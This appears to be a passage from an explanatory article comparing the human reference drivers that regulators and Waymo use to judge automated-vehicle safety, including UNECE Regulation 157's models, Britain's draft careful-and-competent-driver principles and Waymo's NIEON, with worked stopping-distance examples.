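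This model driver is never tired or distracted, because it always brakes after a delay of 1.15 seconds, but the delay is still a human one. Suppose the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h when a car doing 40 km/h cuts in. The model driver needs a gap of 10.0 m to avoid a collision, counted from the moment it notices the cut-in. A system with the same brakes and a reaction time of 0.2 seconds needs 4.7 m. At a gap of 7 m, the model driver would crash, so the regulation would count the crash as unpreventable even though the faster system could have avoided it. UNECE acknowledges that such cases may exist.

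The second model anticipates danger and starts braking gently. Its safe distance is

$$d_{\text{safe}} = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2b_o} + d_1$$

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the car ahead, τ is a reaction time of 0.75 seconds, b is comfortable braking of 4 m/s², b_o is the other car's hardest braking of 7 m/s², and d₁ is a 2 m gap once both have stopped. The model itself can brake at up to 6 m/s². With both cars at 60 km/h, the safe distance is 29.4 m, which divides as follows.

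| Reason for the distance | Metres |
|---|---|
| Reaction time | 12.5 |
| Braking comfortably instead of as hard as possible | 11.6 |
| The car ahead may brake harder | 3.3 |
| Gap after stopping | 2.0 |

With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, the first row would shrink to 3.3 m and the total to 20.2 m. The comfort allowance would stay the same because it depends on the passengers, not on the machine's reaction time. The total can be divided this cleanly because someone wrote down every number, but few recordings of human driving allow it.

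The regulation also sets some margins directly. Its original 2021 text, reproduced by Lexploria, requires a time gap to the car ahead that rises from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds (26.7 m) at 60 km/h. Even a system that reacts quickly has to keep this distance, so the whole gap is part of the specification, like a full stop at an empty junction.

The model drivers may not be realistic. Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, reconstructed 38 near-crashes in which American drivers had braked for a car cutting in. They replaced each driver's reaction with the models' responses.

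In the events where the first model responded, it braked a median of 0.5 seconds later than the human, and it braked later in 79% of them. It crashed in three events, all involving a car moving sideways quickly, which the model's fixed delay did not take into account. The second model never crashed, but it braked a median of 0.7 seconds earlier than the humans and more than 2 seconds earlier in five events. In one event it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

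Olleja and colleagues conclude that the first model is not careful enough and the second may be too careful. The comparison probably makes the first model look better than it is, because two-thirds of the human drivers were under 35 and the researchers doubt that the group drove better than average. But all 38 events were near-crashes, so the sample includes no cases where the human failed to avoid a collision. The researchers also point out that the regulation gives no source for the first model's numbers.

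A broader UN regulation does not set such numbers. UN News (2026) reported in June that new global rules require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes this as a general concept and does not presume that any one way of applying it is better than the others. Manufacturers must explain their method and appropriately select and interpret any data on human drivers. This flexibility means they can avoid using an unrealistic model driver, but two companies may also measure their cars against different human drivers.

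### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write a *Statement of safety principles* (2024) for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The government must design these principles to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

The government published a draft of the statement in June 2026. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) says comments close on 9 September and expects the statement to go to Parliament in 2027. The standard is in the Act, but its detailed meaning was still in draft during 2026.

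In the Department for Transport's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the government says a careful and competent driver is better than average, because the average includes people who are impaired, distracted or intoxicated. It proposes to require automated cars only to match careful and competent drivers. It argues that a higher standard has no agreed definition and could delay cars that would make roads safer. Some respondents considered the proposed standard too low for machines, while one warned that a very cautious automated car could provoke aggressive driving by people around it.

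The draft lists ten principles and sets no numerical target. One is that vehicles should adapt to road and weather conditions and "maintain safe margins", but the draft doesn't specify how wide these should be. Another requires vehicles to obey speed limits, which would rule out the kind of exemption Tesla requested from European regulators.

Under the tenth principle, when a developer uses human data to show that a vehicle is safe, the data should be sufficiently representative of British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules. This would exclude drunk and presumably tired drivers, as well as those who speed or roll through stop signs. It would not exclude drivers for lawful habits, such as following trucks more closely than cars or leaving an extra second because they brake clumsily.

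The Department for Transport also describes a more definite Dutch standard, under which the vehicle authority RDW defines the careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This standard would exclude more clumsy drivers than the British wording does, though a good examiner may still have personal habits.

Averages can hide problems even when the data meet these conditions. RoSPA, a British accident-prevention charity, warned in response to an earlier government call for evidence that overall comparisons with human drivers may mask important differences, because people's performance varies with experience, impairment and conditions. A car could match careful drivers overall while being much safer on dry motorways and more dangerous near schools.

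### Waymo's always-attentive driver

Waymo has its own reference driver, called NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". According to Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* (2022), NIEON models how quickly such a person would respond to an imminent crash and what they would do to avoid it. Waymo says it judges new software by comparing how well its cars and the model avoid crashes and serious injuries in urgent situations.

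The model driver is by definition never tired, drunk or distracted. A later paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026), says that no such driver exists in the human population, since nobody is always attentive. But *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System*, by Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, describes the model as fitted to data from ordinary human driving, so it responds with the delay of an attentive person.

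NIEON also takes the events before a conflict as given, so it can show whether a car reacts well enough but not whether it kept a wide enough margin beforehand, for example by slowing down earlier. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 24 m ahead, and the reference driver reacts in 1 second and brakes at 7 m/s². From 40 km/h, the driver stops in 20 m. From 50 km/h, the driver would need 28 m and hits the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. If the model starts from the higher speed, the collision looks unavoidable, although approaching at 40 km/h would have prevented it.

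Waymo (2026), in *Introducing Waymo's New Reference Model for Human Collision Avoidance*, describes a successor that could fill part of this gap. The model, ReD, which Waymo developed with researchers at TU Delft, updates its predictions of what other road users will do, chooses between braking and swerving, and can act early enough to avoid a conflict. But to judge whether a driver was cautious enough before a conflict arose, its designers have to decide how much uncertainty a careful driver would accept, which again requires either human data or a value judgement.

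### Human limits in the reference drivers

The four standards exclude similar faults but keep different human features.

| Reference driver | Excluded by definition | Kept from people |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157, first model | Tiredness and distraction | A delay of 1.15 seconds, and no braking until danger is close |
| Regulation 157, second model | Tiredness and distraction | A reaction time of 0.75 seconds, and a preference for gentle braking |
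| Britain's draft principles | Impairment, distraction and rule-breaking | Any lawful habit |
| Waymo's NIEON | Impairment and looking away | An attentive person's response time, and the speed and position before the conflict |

All four reference drivers set a minimum level of performance, so a machine can satisfy them in more than one way. A car that reacts in 0.2 seconds could keep the second model's 29.4 m gap and be safer than the model, or shorten the gap to 20.2 m and be as safe as the model if the car ahead brakes. The best-margin calculation for an unsteady hand gives a smaller margin for a more capable machine, but the right size depends on how bad a collision would be, and none of the reference drivers includes a value for that.

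Whoever chooses the human data must also decide which drivers are careful. Following distance may be a poor criterion, even though recordings show it clearly, because drivers who kept longer headways in van Winsum's simulator studies tended to brake and steer less skilfully. An engineer who selected the drivers with the longest gaps could mistake people who needed the extra room for careful drivers, and so give a fast-reacting car the margins of less skilled drivers.
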